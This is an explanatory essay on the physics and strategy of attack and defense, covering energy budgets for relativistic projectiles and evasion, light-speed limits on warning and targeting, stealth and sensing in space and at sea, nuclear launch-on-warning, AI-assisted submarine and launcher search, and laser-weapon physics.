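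### Delivering the energy and getting out of its way

An attacker needs more energy than it takes to destroy the target, because the energy also has to be delivered. For a rocket, the extra energy can be enormous. With exhaust at a tenth of the speed of light, a rocket must start with about 2.5 million times its final mass to reach 0.9 times the speed of light. Pushing the projectile with a laser avoids this large starting mass. But even a perfectly reflecting sail would turn only about three quarters of the light's energy into motion by the time it reached that speed, and the attacker never gets the projectile's mass back. Hitting the target with the beam itself wastes much less energy if the attacker can focus it there, because light crosses empty space with almost no loss.

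Sometimes the attacker does not have to supply most of the energy. Changing the speed of a 10-kilometer asteroid by one centimeter per second with chemical rockets would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ joules. If this turned a near miss into a collision with Earth, the impact would release about ten million times as much energy. But a defender who noticed early enough could undo the change with a push of similar size, so the asteroid's energy gives neither side a lasting advantage.

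Moving the target can be cheaper still. NASA called the International Space Station "the most heavily shielded spacecraft ever flown" in The Spokesman-Review's *Space Station keeps dodging debris from China's 2007 satellite weapon test*, but the station still moves out of the way of larger debris. On April 30, 2025, a docked cargo ship fired its thrusters for 3 minutes and 33 seconds, according to NASA's *Station Maneuvers to Avoid Orbital Debris* (2025). That raised the station by about half a kilometer to avoid a fragment of a Chinese rocket. It was the station's 41st such maneuver since 1999, according to NASA's *Orbital Debris Quarterly News* (2025).

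The station had to change its speed by only about 0.3 meters per second, which takes roughly 45 kilograms of propellant for a structure of more than 400 tonnes. The burn may well have used more energy than the fragment carried, but it was far cheaper than replacing the station or adding armor thick enough to stop the fragment.

For a mature civilization, the savings could be much larger. A million-tonne space habitat with one day to move 1,000 kilometers would need a delta-v of about 12 meters per second. Chemical rockets could provide this with about 4,000 tonnes of propellant and 2 × 10¹³ joules. Accelerating a one-kilogram projectile to 0.9 times the speed of light would take the attacker at least 1.2 × 10¹⁷ joules, several thousand times as much. With ten days to move, the habitat would need a tenth of the energy. This assumes that the habitat has some warning or keeps moving unpredictably,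 and that the projectile cannot steer well enough to follow.

A planet would need a great deal of energy and material to use this defense. To shift the Earth by its own diameter within a year, its inhabitants could throw rock into space like rocket exhaust, which would take at least 2.7 × 10²⁸ joules and about 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms of rock. The Sun emits that much energy in about a minute, but it is tens of thousands of times the energy of a projectile that could ruin the surface.

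Copies and spare capacity also make repair easier. Millidge recommends that a defending civilization keep redundant copies of its minds and hold reserve industry in obscure orbits, switched off so that it gives off little heat. An attacker would then have to find and destroy every site to prevent rebuilding. This works for anything the defender can copy, but not for a unique ecosystem or for people who have no backup.

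Destroying a target takes less energy than building it mainly when the target is unique or the plans are lost. Destroying takes less energy than shielding when the target is large, exposed and fixed, such as a city, the surface of a planet or a structure around a star, but small targets deep in rock can often force the attacker to use more energy than the defender. Destroying takes more energy than moving the target out of the way if the target is light and has time to move, and less if it is a planet. The argument that physical law decides the balance requires physical law to favor the same side consistently, and it does not, even when only energy is counted.

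## How the speed of light limits warning and aim

A low-mass target needs few resources to dodge an attack if it has enough warning. The speed of light limits that warning, because no signal of the launch can reach the target faster than light. It also makes aiming harder, because the attacker sees the target only where it was when the light left it.

### Warning time

Suppose an attacker at distance d launches a weapon at speed v. The weapon arrives after a time d/v, and light from the launch arrives after d/c. Warning time, the time between the defender's first possible sight of an attack and its arrival, is therefore at most

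d/v − d/c = d(1/v − 1/c)

A beam travels at the speed of light, so it arrives without warning. For a projectile at 90% of the speed of light, the warning is one ninth of the time light takes to cover the distance. A launch from one light-hour away, somewhat farther than Jupiter is from the Sun, gives at most 400 seconds. A launch from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, gives about 278,000 years. Millidge and Wiblin both put this at 250,000 years, which is slightly too low. When light from the launch arrives, the projectile still has 250,000 light-years to go, which takes it 278,000 years.

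These figures assume that the defender sees the launch. A defender who first notices the projectile at Neptune's distance from the Sun, about four light-hours out, has less than half an hour before impact. The defender may not be able to detect it at all.

An attacker can shorten the warning by using more energy. At 0.99 times the speed of light, the 400 seconds shrink to 36, and each kilogram needs about 4.7 times as much energy as at 0.9. Very close to the speed of light, doubling the energy cuts the warning to a quarter, but the warning never reaches zero. A projectile from Andromeda at 0.999999 times the speed of light would need about 550 times as much energy per kilogram as one at 0.9, and light from its launch would still arrive two and a half years before it.

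Lookouts near the attacker cannot give warning of a beam, because their messages travel no faster than the beam does. The attacker's preparations can give warning if they are visible. If the attacker spends a month turning its mirrors toward the target, the defender sees them start to turn a month before the beam arrives, whatever the distance. But Millidge points out that a civilization could use the same equipment to transmit power in peacetime, so having the equipment would not reveal hostile intent.

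### Targeting lag

Light from a target at distance d takes d/c to reach the attacker, and a beam fired immediately takes another d/c to reach the target. The targeting lag, which is the age of the attacker's information when the weapon arrives, is therefore 2d/c. For a projectile that travels at speed v and cannot steer, the lag is longer, at d/c + d/v.

The last column of the table shows how far a target ends up from its predicted position if it changes its velocity by 1 meter per second, a slow walking pace, just as the light leaves it. The figures ignore gravity.

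| Distance | Longest warning of a beam | Longest warning of a projectile at 0.9c | Targeting lag of a beam | Displacement of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 light-second | 0 | 0.11 seconds | 2 seconds | 2 meters |
| 1 light-hour | 0 | 400 seconds | 2 hours | 7 kilometers |
| 1 light-year | 0 | 41 days | 2 years | 63,000 kilometers |
| 2.5 million light-years | 0 | 278,000 years | 5 million years | about 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance |

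Suppose an attacker fires a beam one kilometer wide at a space habitat of the same width, knowing only that the habitat's velocity may have changed by up to 1 meter per second in any direction. From one light-second away, a single shot will hit it. From one light-hour, the attacker would need about 200 shots to cover every place the habitat might be. From one light-year, the attacker would need about 16 billion.

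### Moving without a warning

One objection to the idea that distance protects defenders is that they cannot dodge a weapon they cannot see coming. A beam gives no warning, and a projectile travelling close to the speed of light gives very little.

A defender who constantly moves in random directions doesn't need a warning, so the objection applies only to one who waits for a warning before moving. The attacker aims using light that left the habitat earlier, and the beam misses because the habitat has since changed course. The movement has to be random because an attacker who watches for long enough could learn a regular pattern.

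Continual movement uses propellant, and the amount depends steeply on distance. Suppose the one-kilometer habitat wants to be up to 100 kilometers from its predicted position whenever a beam might arrive, so that the attacker needs about 40,000 shots to be sure of a hit. It then has to make a new random change of velocity about once per targeting lag:

- If the attacker is one light-second away, the habitat needs a change of 50 kilometers per second every two seconds, which would crush everyone on board.
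- If the attacker is one light-hour away, it needs 14 meters per second every two hours. This adds up to a delta-v of about 60 kilometers per second each year, more than a rocket could keep up for long.
- If the attacker is one light-year away, it needs less than 2 millimeters per second every two years.

The delta-v needed per year for random evasion is inversely proportional to the square of the distance. Evasion therefore needs almost no delta-v between stars, but between planets it needs so much that it is practical only for short periods or for small targets.

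The attacker could also widen the beam to cover every place the habitat might be. Millidge expects this to dilute a beam from a whole galaxy until it only warms its targets moderately. But if the habitat could change its velocity by only 1 meter per second, the beam would need to cover a disc with a radius of 1,000 times the Earth–Sun distance, and a beam of 10³⁵ watts would still be about 900 times as intense there as sunlight at the Earth. Changes of up to 100 meters per second would make the disc's area 10,000 times as large and reduce the intensity to about a tenth of sunlight. The habitat would also have to leave its star, because gravity would otherwise keep it within a much smaller region. This supports Millidge's advice to spread people and industry among free-flying habitats that carry their own fuel.

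Random evasion works less well against a projectile that can steer, because the projectile gets fresher information about its target as it approaches. If it makes its last correction one light-second from the target, at 0.9 times the speed of light, its information will be only about two seconds old at impact. Early corrections need little propellant, but late ones can need a lot. The same projectile would need a sideways speed of 15 kilometers per second to shift its path by 60,000 kilometers starting one light-hour out. Millidge considers guided projectiles the right weapon against mobile habitats. But every projectile travels slower than light, so an attacker who wants this better aim has to accept some chance that the defender will be warned.

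### Why planets and stars gain nothing

The Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometers per second. During the two-hour targeting lag of a beam fired from one light-hour away, it travels about 215,000 kilometers, or 17 times its own diameter. The attacker can still hit it, because gravity determines its path and the attacker can calculate where it will be; a target can make the shot miss only by moving unpredictably.

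The inhabitants of a planet could try to make its motion less predictable. With an attacker one light-year away, Earth's inhabitants would have to throw about 10²⁰ kilograms of rock into space every two years to keep shifting the planet by its own diameter.

A far smaller push would be enough against a beam from Andromeda, since a change in speed of a tenth of a micrometer per second would shift the planet by an Earth diameter over five million years. But the planet would still be somewhere near its known orbit, which is only about 74,000 Earth diameters long. Millidge's beam would need about two milliseconds to deliver the Earth's binding energy, so it could sweep the entire orbit in about three minutes.

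Stars are even harder to move, and Millidge expects their orbits to stay highly predictable over millions of years. Suppose an attacker measures a star's position twice, a thousand years apart, each time to within a kilometer. If they also know the gravity of everything nearby, they can predict the star's position five million years ahead to within several thousand kilometers. That error is small compared with the width of a star like the Sun, which is 1.4 million kilometers across. A Dyson swarm has to stay around its star, so it is about as easy to aim at.

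### Missile warning on Earth

The speed of light hardly matters for missiles on Earth. A signal crosses 10,000 kilometers in a thirtieth of a second. A long-range missile takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States from Russia, according to the Congressional Research Service. A missile fired from a submarine closer to the coast might take half as long.

In principle, almost all of the flight time is available as warning. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes how the United States uses it. Satellites detect the heat of a launch almost immediately, and ground radars can pick up an intercontinental missile about 10 minutes after launch, depending on where it came from. The president then has less than 10 minutes to decide. Sending the order can take one minute, and land-based missiles can fire two minutes after crews receive it. If the president waited for the radars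 and used the full 10 minutes, these steps would take about 23 minutes of a 30-minute flight. Against a 15-minute attack, the decision and launch alone would take up to 13 minutes.

Part of the delay comes from checking that the attack is real. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, examines the missile warning rules issued in 2011 by the US command in charge of nuclear forces. The system confirms an attack on North America using two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, infrared satellites and radar. In a regional war, short-range missiles have such short flight times that commanders accept more false reports to get warnings faster. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of false reports but never eliminate them.

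Hypersonic gliders can be slower than ballistic missiles, despite their reputation for cutting warning times. A rocket releases a glider to maneuver through the upper atmosphere, while a ballistic missile coasts through space for most of its flight. *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (Tracy and Wright, 2021) compared the two in simulations using the same booster. Over intercontinental distances, air drag made the glider slower than a ballistic missile on a low, flat trajectory, but somewhat faster than one on the usual high arc. Ground radar cannot see a low-flying glider until it is within a few hundred kilometers, because the Earth's curvature hides it. But satellites would see the launch, and the glider's hot surface would keep it visible to them for most of its flight.

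A glider does keep the defender from knowing its target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the United States would probably detect the launch but could not predict the flight path. China has also tested a glider on a rocket that first enters orbit. Such a weapon could approach over the South Pole and avoid the sensors that watch the northern routes, which would shorten the warning further. This gap comes from where the United States has put its sensors, so better coverage could close it.

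### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing missiles after sensors detect an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. It appeals to countries that keep missiles in silos, because a silo, like a planet, cannot dodge and the attacker knows exactly where it is. A submarine is like a habitat that moves at random. At 20 kilometers per hour, it could be anywhere within 10 kilometers of its last known position by the end of a 30-minute missile flight.

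The United States adopted a version of this posture in 1979, according to War on the Rocks, a national security magazine. Planners allowed at least five minutes for the launch, leaving 25 minutes for detection, assessment, communication and the president's decision, which nobody can reverse once the missiles are in flight.

The danger is a false alarm. In 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly warned residents of an incoming missile. Knight-Boyle notes that the agency took 38 minutes to text them a correction, longer than a missile takes to arrive from Russia. The armed forces had detected no missile, but the same mistake could be much more dangerous during a crisis.

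The Carnegie Endowment (2019) recommends a delayed option it calls "decide under attack", because a rushed president might respond to a false warning or fail to respond to a real attack. A country can wait if it could still retaliate after an attack, a capability that American submarines help to provide. According to the Congressional Research Service, defenders of prompt launch reply that the president can already choose to wait, and that having both options strengthens deterrence. They also doubt that a president would mistake ambiguous signals for an all-out attack. The pressure to decide within minutes depends partly on where a country keeps its weapons, which is a choice and not fixed by physical law.

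### What faster decisions can gain

Computers could shorten the time it takes to assess an attack, decide what to do and send orders, but they could not make the missile arrive later or the light from its launch arrive sooner. They would also have to wait for evidence, because software that ordered retaliation one second after the satellites reported a launch would do so before radar could confirm it. Better sensors can provide that evidence earlier, and the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed them as a way to reduce the time pressure on American leaders.

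A defender who decides faster can use more of the warning, but the benefit is limited. Suppose a habitat sees the launch of an unguided projectile from one light-hour away and has 400 seconds to escape. It can accelerate at 0.1 meters per second squared, about a hundredth of Earth's gravity. If its crew takes 300 seconds to decide, it moves only 500 meters before the projectile arrives. If a computer decides in one second, it moves almost 8 kilometers. Cutting the decision time from one second to a millisecond adds only 40 meters.

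At one light-second, the warning lasts 0.11 seconds. Even if the decision took no time and the habitat could accelerate a hundred times harder, it would move only about 6 centimeters in that time.

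## Hiding and finding at the limits of sensing

A defender gets warning time only if it notices the attack, and an attacker can aim only at something it has found. How far away each can detect the other depends on how strong a signal the target gives off, how quickly that signal fades with distance, and how well the searcher can tell the target from its surroundings.

### How signals fade with distance

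Heat and light spread out as they travel, so the amount that reaches a sensor falls with the square of the distance. A radar signal spreads twice, once on the way out and once on the way back. The radar equation gives the power of the echo:

P_r = P_t A² σ / (4π λ² R⁴)

P_t is the transmitted power, A the effective area of the antenna, λ the wavelength, R the distance and σ the radar cross-section, which measures how large the target appears to the radar. Doubling the range takes 16 times the power. If the target's direction is already known, doubling the antenna's diameter instead also doubles the range, because a larger antenna both focuses the outgoing beam more tightly and collects more of the echo. In a search, the narrower beam has to be pointed in more directions, so power multiplied by antenna area must still rise 16-fold.

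Because a radar echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, a coating that absorbs 90% of the signal shortens the detection range by only 44%. Cutting the range to a tenth requires suppressing 99.99% of the echo. But the signal has travelled only one way when it reaches the target, so the target can usually detect the radar before the radar detects it.

| Signal | How it fades with distance R | Cost of doubling the range |
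|---|---|---|
| Heat or light from the target | 1/R² | 4 times the sensitivity |
| Magnetic disturbance around a steel hull | 1/R³ | 8 times the sensitivity |
| Radar echo | 1/R⁴ | 16 times the power |

Quantum physics permits a modest improvement in detection. In quantum illumination, the searcher creates two entangled beams of light, whose fluctuations match more closely than classical physics allows. The searcher sends one toward the target and keeps the other to compare with whatever returns. According to *Introduction to quantum radar* (2020), the first analysis predicted a gain of about 60 decibels, a factor of a million. *Quantum illumination with Gaussian states* (Tan and Shapiro, 2008) found a gain of 6 decibels, a factor of four.

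The gain is in the exponent of the error probability. After M signals, that probability is at most e^(−MR)/2, where R is now a rate. *Gaussian-state quantum-illumination receivers for target detection* (2009) gives the rate as κN_S/4N_B for laser light and κN_S/N_B for entangled light. κ is the fraction of the light that returns, N_S is the average number of photons in each signal, and N_B is the average number of background photons. When the bound for laser light is 4%, the bound for entangled light is about 0.002%.

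These formulas hold for weak signals, heavy losses and a bright background. *Quantum Illumination and Quantum Radar* (2023) reports that the factor of four is the theoretical maximum. That factor extends a radar's range by only 41%, the same gain as quadrupling an ordinary radar's power. *Quantum Illumination Advantage for Classification Among an Arbitrary Library of Targets* (Cox, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) proves that the same factor applies to telling known targets apart, which could help against decoys.

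### Whether there is stealth in space

People who discuss space warfare often claim that there is no stealth in space. Any working machine produces heat, and in a vacuum it can shed that heat only by radiating it or ejecting hot material. A surface at 300 kelvin, about room temperature, emits roughly 460 watts per square meter, and the sky behind it is below 3 kelvin.

Suppose a spacecraft gives off one megawatt at that temperature. A telescope with a 10-meter mirror, as far from the craft as the Earth is from the Sun, would collect about 25,000 of its photons every second. From a light-year away, it would collect about one every two days, but a mirror 1,000 kilometers wide would collect some 60,000 a second from that distance. Hiding a working spacecraft is therefore hard within a planetary system, and between stars the difficulty depends on how large a mirror the searcher can build.

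A craft that cools its hull must still radiate or store its heat. At 30 kelvin, each square meter emits a ten-thousandth as much heat as at 300 kelvin, so the craft would need about 22 square kilometers of radiating area to lose the same megawatt. It could store the heat for a while, but absorbing one megawatt by melting ice takes about 260 tonnes a day.

The craft could instead send its heat away from the searcher. The sunlit side of the James Webb Space Telescope's sunshield reaches about 380 kelvin, while the other side stays near 40 kelvin. A square meter at 40 kelvin emits about 1/3,000 as much heat as one at room temperature. Optics cannot make heat radiation more intense than it was at its source, so sending the same heat into a narrower cone at the same temperature requires a wider outlet. A craft emitting a megawatt at 300 kelvin would need an outlet at least 300 meters wide to keep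 the heat within 10 degrees of one direction. Observers in more than 99% of the sky would then see none of this heat, but the method fails if the searcher has lookouts on all sides.

An object that does no work is easier to hide. A dark rock at 100 times the Earth's distance from the Sun has a temperature of about 28 kelvin and reflects very little sunlight. Glare can hide even a warm object. Nobody saw the Chelyabinsk object coming because it approached from the direction of the Sun.

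A relativistic projectile cannot stay cold in a galaxy, because it collides with the gas between the stars. At 0.9 times the speed of light, in gas with one atom per cubic centimeter, each square meter of its front receives about 120 kilowatts. A solid sphere would warm to about 850 kelvin, and its motion would concentrate the glow toward the target. If the sphere were 10 meters across, a 10-meter telescope one light-hour away would collect more than 100,000 photons per second from it. Present-day sky surveys can record objects that faint, but they need days to cover the sky. The projectile would arrive only 400 seconds after the light it emitted at that distance, so the defender would have to watch the whole sky continuously.

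### Finding a dispersed civilization

Millidge argues that a civilization dispersed among many mobile habitats is hard to target. *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?* objects that the habitats would together radiate as much waste heat as a concentrated civilization using the same energy. The objection is correct, so dispersal cannot hide the civilization's existence. Whether an attacker could find each habitat depends on the attacker's telescopes.

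Because of the diffraction limit, a visible-light telescope needs an aperture about 100 times the Earth–Sun distance to separate two objects one kilometer apart at a distance of 2.5 million light-years. Objects at room temperature radiate heat at wavelengths about 20 times as long, so separating them by that heat would require an aperture about 2,000 times the Earth–Sun distance. Many smaller mirrors spread over that width could in principle provide the same resolution, just as radio astronomers combine signals from dishes on different continents.

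Detecting a lone habitat requires only enough light. A spherical habitat one kilometer across at 300 kelvin emits about 1.4 billion watts. Astronomers in Andromeda would need mirrors with about 430 times the area of the Earth's disc to receive one of its photons per second. A Dyson swarm would have far more area. Without fine resolution, though, the habitat's photons would be mixed with light from stars and warm dust along the same line of sight.

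Physics therefore allows a mature civilization in Andromeda to map habitats in the Milky Way, though doing so would take enormous resources. The map would be of little use for aiming because the targeting lag is five million years. At one light-year, a telescope about 115,000 kilometers wide could map the habitats by their heat, and the lag would be only two years. Millidge's claim holds between galaxies because the information is old, but it is much weaker between neighboring stars.

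### Decoys

A decoy only has to match the target in the signals the searcher measures. Near a star, it can imitate a habitat's heat with little material and no power source. A black balloon at the Earth's distance from the Sun warms to about 280 kelvin, so it glows almost like an inhabited structure. If the balloon were one kilometer across and made of plastic a hundredth of a millimeter thick, its mass would be about 44 tonnes. A million-tonne habitat has as much mass as more than 20,000 of these balloons.

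The searcher can look for a property that is harder to copy. Sunlight pushes a balloon this light about 500 meters off course in an hour but hardly moves the habitat. The decoy could cancel the push with a thruster of about four newtons, but the searcher could then look for the exhaust. Each additional kind of measurement increases the resources needed to build a convincing decoy, until it takes as much to build as the real thing. Missile defenders face the same problem when warheads travel among decoys.

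Greater sensitivity can even help the deceiver. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that a more sensitive magnetic sensor would be very easy to fool with decoys that imitate a submarine's magnetic field. A recording of a submarine played through an underwater loudspeaker may be enough to fool sonar.

### Seawater and rock

Signals weaken as they spread through empty space, but empty space absorbs almost none of their energy. Seawater absorbs radio waves because it conducts electricity, so their strength falls exponentially with distance. At 10 kilohertz, a very low radio frequency, it falls by almost two thirds every 2.5 meters. Even if its signal did not spread at all, a radar at that frequency with the entire power of the Sun would get back roughly one photon every 600,000 years from a submarine 100 meters down, too few for any improvement in data processing to help.

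That much power would also boil the oceans in about ten seconds. Hiding therefore protects only against an attacker who is unable or unwilling to destroy the whole hiding place. A civilization with a Dyson swarm could easily supply the energy, but an attacker who wanted the planet intact could not use this method.

Other signals travel farther through seawater, but each has limits:

- Blue light can penetrate tens of meters of clear water. Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need about 2,000 laser pulses per second, with a total power of about 2 kilowatts, to detect a submarine in its path. Clouds would block it, and they cover 50% to nearly 80% of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. Any other object 10 meters across would cause a false detection.
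- Magnetic fields pass through water, but the disturbance from a submarine falls with the cube of distance. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, calculates that a sensor ten times as sensitive has only slightly more than twice the range. One manufacturer claims a range of 1,200 meters for its current detector, which already uses quantum effects. Reaching 12 kilometers would take 1,000 times the sensitivity, and natural magnetic noise would interfere long before that.
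- Low-frequency sound can cross an ocean, but modern submarines make very little of it. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

Nuclear reactors inevitably produce neutrinos, which pass through water and rock almost unhindered. Most also pass through detectors undetected, so a 1,000-tonne detector 10 kilometers from a 100-megawatt reactor would register only about one neutrino a day. A technologically mature searcher could build far larger detectors, but a submarine could run on stored energy instead of a reactor.

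Rock hides things from light and radar even better than seawater does, but a tunnel can't move and needs an entrance. Once an attacker learns where the tunnel is, the defender has to rely on its depth for protection.

### Searching for submarines

Navies hide nuclear missiles in submarines to keep a second strike. If a searcher sweeps a strip of width w at speed v through an area A, the probability that it has found a randomly moving target by time t is

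P = 1 − e^(−wvt/A)

Stefanick applies this to American attack submarines hunting Russian or Chinese missile submarines. Ten hunters search 3 million square kilometers for five targets. Each hunter moves at 10 kilometers per hour and detects everything within 10 kilometers. The example favors the hunters, because they know which part of the area each target is in, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. If the targets stayed still, the search would take 63 days. If the targets move, the hunters need about 180 days for a 95% chance of finding any given submarine. The chance of finding all five is about 10% after 60 days and only 77% after 180 days.

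Intelligence can shorten such a search by picking better places to look or extracting weaker signals from noise. But making a detector more sensitive also makes it report more noise as targets. Searchers join successive detections into tracks, and false detections produce false tracks. Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking can fail "even with unlimited computing resources". A better algorithm can approach the limit set by the data, but to get past that limit the searcher needs more sensors, larger ones, or ones closer to the target.

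### Whether sensors are eroding concealment

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that technology was making nuclear forces easier to destroy. According to their summary, the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, better accuracy raised an American submarine warhead's chance of destroying a hardened silo from about 9% in 1985 to about 90% in 2017. Silos offered less protection, so survival depended more on hiding.

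Lieber and Press thought hiding was becoming harder too. The American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. Since then, the United States has gained better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and it can process and send their data much faster. Lieber and Press also pointed to periods of the Cold War when the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

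Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, accepted the trend Lieber and Press described but thought they might have exaggerated its effects. Current submarine capabilities are secret, so their case relied on Cold War data about Soviet boats. Their detailed analysis of mobile launchers covered North Korea's roads, and they conceded in a footnote that it did not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia or China. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for including American submarines.

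The Cold War example is evidence about engineering and geography more than physics, because Soviet submarines were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Sources disagree about how noisy China's current submarines are. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* calls them two orders of magnitude noisier than American and Russian ones and concludes that China has to rely on its mobile missiles. Stefanick cites Chinese claims that the submarines were already about as quiet as an older American attack submarine, and a retired American intelligence officer who doubted that the US Navy could find them reliably in a crisis.

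Mobile launchers lack the cover of the ocean, and a telescope 3 meters wide in orbit 500 kilometers up can resolve details of 20 centimeters or smaller, but the searcher has to keep track of them as they move. A truck that moves at 60 kilometers per hour could be anywhere in about 11,000 square kilometers an hour after its last sighting, but only in about 3 square kilometers after a minute. More satellites can therefore greatly reduce the search area by shortening the time between sightings. Even so, if a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and receives no updates in flight, the truck could by then be anywhere in an area of up to 2,800 square kilometers. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* notes that launchers are easy to destroy once an attacker has accurate, current positions.

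### AI and the search for hidden weapons

AI can help with part of this problem. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that the United States probably collects more data on launchers than human analysts can process. Intelligence can remove this limit on data processing. Software trained on images of launchers could reduce the area to be searched and attacked by orders of magnitude. Winter-Levy's co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and movement at night or under cloud. Radar works through cloud and darkness, but neither radar nor software can detect a truck in a tunnel.

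Opinions about submarines differ more. A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, predicted that AI and connected sensors could make the oceans transparent by the 2030s. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes a scenario in which AI coordinates swarms of uncrewed vessels that locate and follow missile submarines. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without transmitting, could improve detection, and only gradually. He considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

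Stefanick reached a similar conclusion and estimated the size of the swarm. If underwater drones can communicate secretly over 10 kilometers, which he considered generous, relaying the pursuit across 10 million square kilometers takes about 100,000 of them, constantly on station. Navies cannot afford this at present, but it is physically possible. At the same spacing, about 3.6 million drones would cover every ocean on Earth, which would be a small project for a civilization that can build a Dyson swarm. The contest between two mature rivals would then depend more on whether the drones survived and less on the opacity of water.

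A disarming strike also requires near certainty of success. If an attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each of ten submarines, it has only a 60% chance of finding all ten. Winter-Levy notes that a single submarine may carry up to 200 warheads. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a large technological lead could make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. A lead matters because the victim would have no time to respond with decoys or quieter boats. At parity, both sides would have the same algorithms for finding submarines and for deceiving searchers.

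### Why better sensing can favor either side

Sensors make a disarming strike easier when they reveal submarines and launchers, but they also give the victim time to move or retaliate when they reveal incoming missiles. The Institute for Security and Technology's *NC3 Primer on Strategic Warning Decision Support and Adaptive Targeting Subsystems* (2025) describes an American command network that provides early warning as well as communication and includes, by some estimates, more than 200 ground, air and space systems. An attacker that can find every submarine but cannot hide its own launch may still face retaliation from silos.

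Stefanick treats the hunt for a missile submarine as two simultaneous random searches: an attack submarine looks for the missile submarine while seabed sensors listen for the attack submarine. If the sensors are four times as likely to make a detection in any given hour, there is an 80% chance that they will detect the attack submarine before it finds the missile submarine. The missile submarine can also deliberately lead a pursuer past the sensors.

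Sensors are easier to install and maintain close to home. Graham and Singer, in *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, describe a planned five-layer network, from the seabed to space, that would make it harder for American submarines to hide. Erickson (2026), in *Statement for the Record*, finds that China's ability to detect submarines is improving near its coast but remains much more limited farther out. Such a network could protect China's missile submarines from American forces hunting them without exposing American missile submarines in the open ocean.

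Which side benefits from hiding also depends on the attacker's aim. If the attacker wants to destroy the other side's nuclear forces, a missile submarine it cannot find makes this harder and shifts the balance toward defense. If the attacker wants to destroy a city, the hidden submarine is the attacker's weapon, and finding it helps the defender.

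## What physics allows beam weapons to do

Once a searcher has found a target, a beam is the fastest way to hit it. Whether the beam damages the target depends on how tightly the weapon can focus the beam and how long it stays on one spot.

### From power to damage

A laser weapon has a source that generates the light, a mirror that focuses it and a tracking system that holds it on the target. If the laser has a power P and holds the spot still for a time t, the diffraction formula for the spot's radius, r = 1.22λL/D, gives a fluence of about

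F = Pt / (πr²) = PtD² / (4.7λ²L²)

Doubling the power doubles the fluence. Doubling the mirror's width D or halving the wavelength λ quadruples it, and doubling the distance L cuts it to a quarter.

A one-megawatt laser with a wavelength of one micrometer and a 10-meter mirror can focus its beam to a spot 12 centimeters in radius on a missile 1,000 kilometers away. About a sixth of the light falls outside the spot, and the rest delivers an average of 1.8 kilowatts per square centimeter. Keeping the beam on one patch of the missile takes the same precision as keeping a pointer on a coin 200 kilometers away. The laser also has to aim ahead, because a missile flying at 5 kilometers per second moves 33 meters in the time light takes to travel from the missile to the laser and back.

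The time the beam needs depends on the missile's skin. Melting through 2 millimeters of aluminum takes about 0.6 kilojoules per square centimeter. This would take a third of a second if the metal absorbed all the light, and about three seconds if it reflected 90%. A carbon coating of one gram per square centimeter could absorb about 60 kilojoules per square centimeter, so the beam would need more than half a minute.

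A missile can also spin to spread the heat. The laser can follow one patch of skin only while that patch faces it, which is at most half of each turn. At one turn per second, each patch is heated for at most half a second and then has at least half a second to cool. Spinning doesn't help against a very short, intense pulse, which vaporizes the surface so suddenly that the recoil can break the structure underneath.

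### What the air does to a beam

Air absorbs and scatters some of the light. The best wavelengths for sending power up from the ground are 0.4 to 1 micrometer, according to *Science and Technology of Directed Energy Weapons*, a 1987 study by Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis for the American Physical Society. Air molecules scatter shorter wavelengths more strongly, and water vapor absorbs many longer ones. The share of light that gets through falls exponentially with distance. If haze lets 10% through 5 kilometers, it lets only 1% through 10 kilometers and 0.01% through 20, so extra power adds little range.

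Turbulence blurs the beam because pockets of warm and cool air bend light by different amounts. It typically blurs starlight by about one arcsecond. The same blur would widen the spot's radius from 12 centimeters to about 2.4 meters and reduce the fluence by a factor of 400. Adaptive optics can correct much of this. A sensor measures how the air distorts light from a reference source near the target, and small motors called actuators bend the mirror to cancel the distortion. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that a ground-based missile defense would need more than 10,000 actuators per mirror, adjusting at least 1,000 times a second. Experiments up to then had used fewer than 100 actuators, at low power.

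A powerful beam also distorts the air. The air absorbs a little of the light, warms and expands, and acts like a lens that spreads the beam. This effect, called thermal blooming, gets worse as the power rises, so beyond some point a stronger laser can deliver less energy to the target. A wider mirror helps because it spreads the heating over more air.

Cloud can block the beam completely. Bloembergen and colleagues calculated that five widely separated laser sites would give a 99.7% chance of clear sky over at least one, and that seven would give 99.97%. Both figures imply that cloud covers each site a little under a third of the time.

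### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to destroy nuclear missiles in flight. The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, investigated several kinds of beam:

- Chemical lasers burn fuels such as hydrogen and fluorine. The reaction leaves molecules with extra energy, which they give off as infrared light. Air absorbs the light of the hydrogen fluoride laser, so it would have to operate in space.
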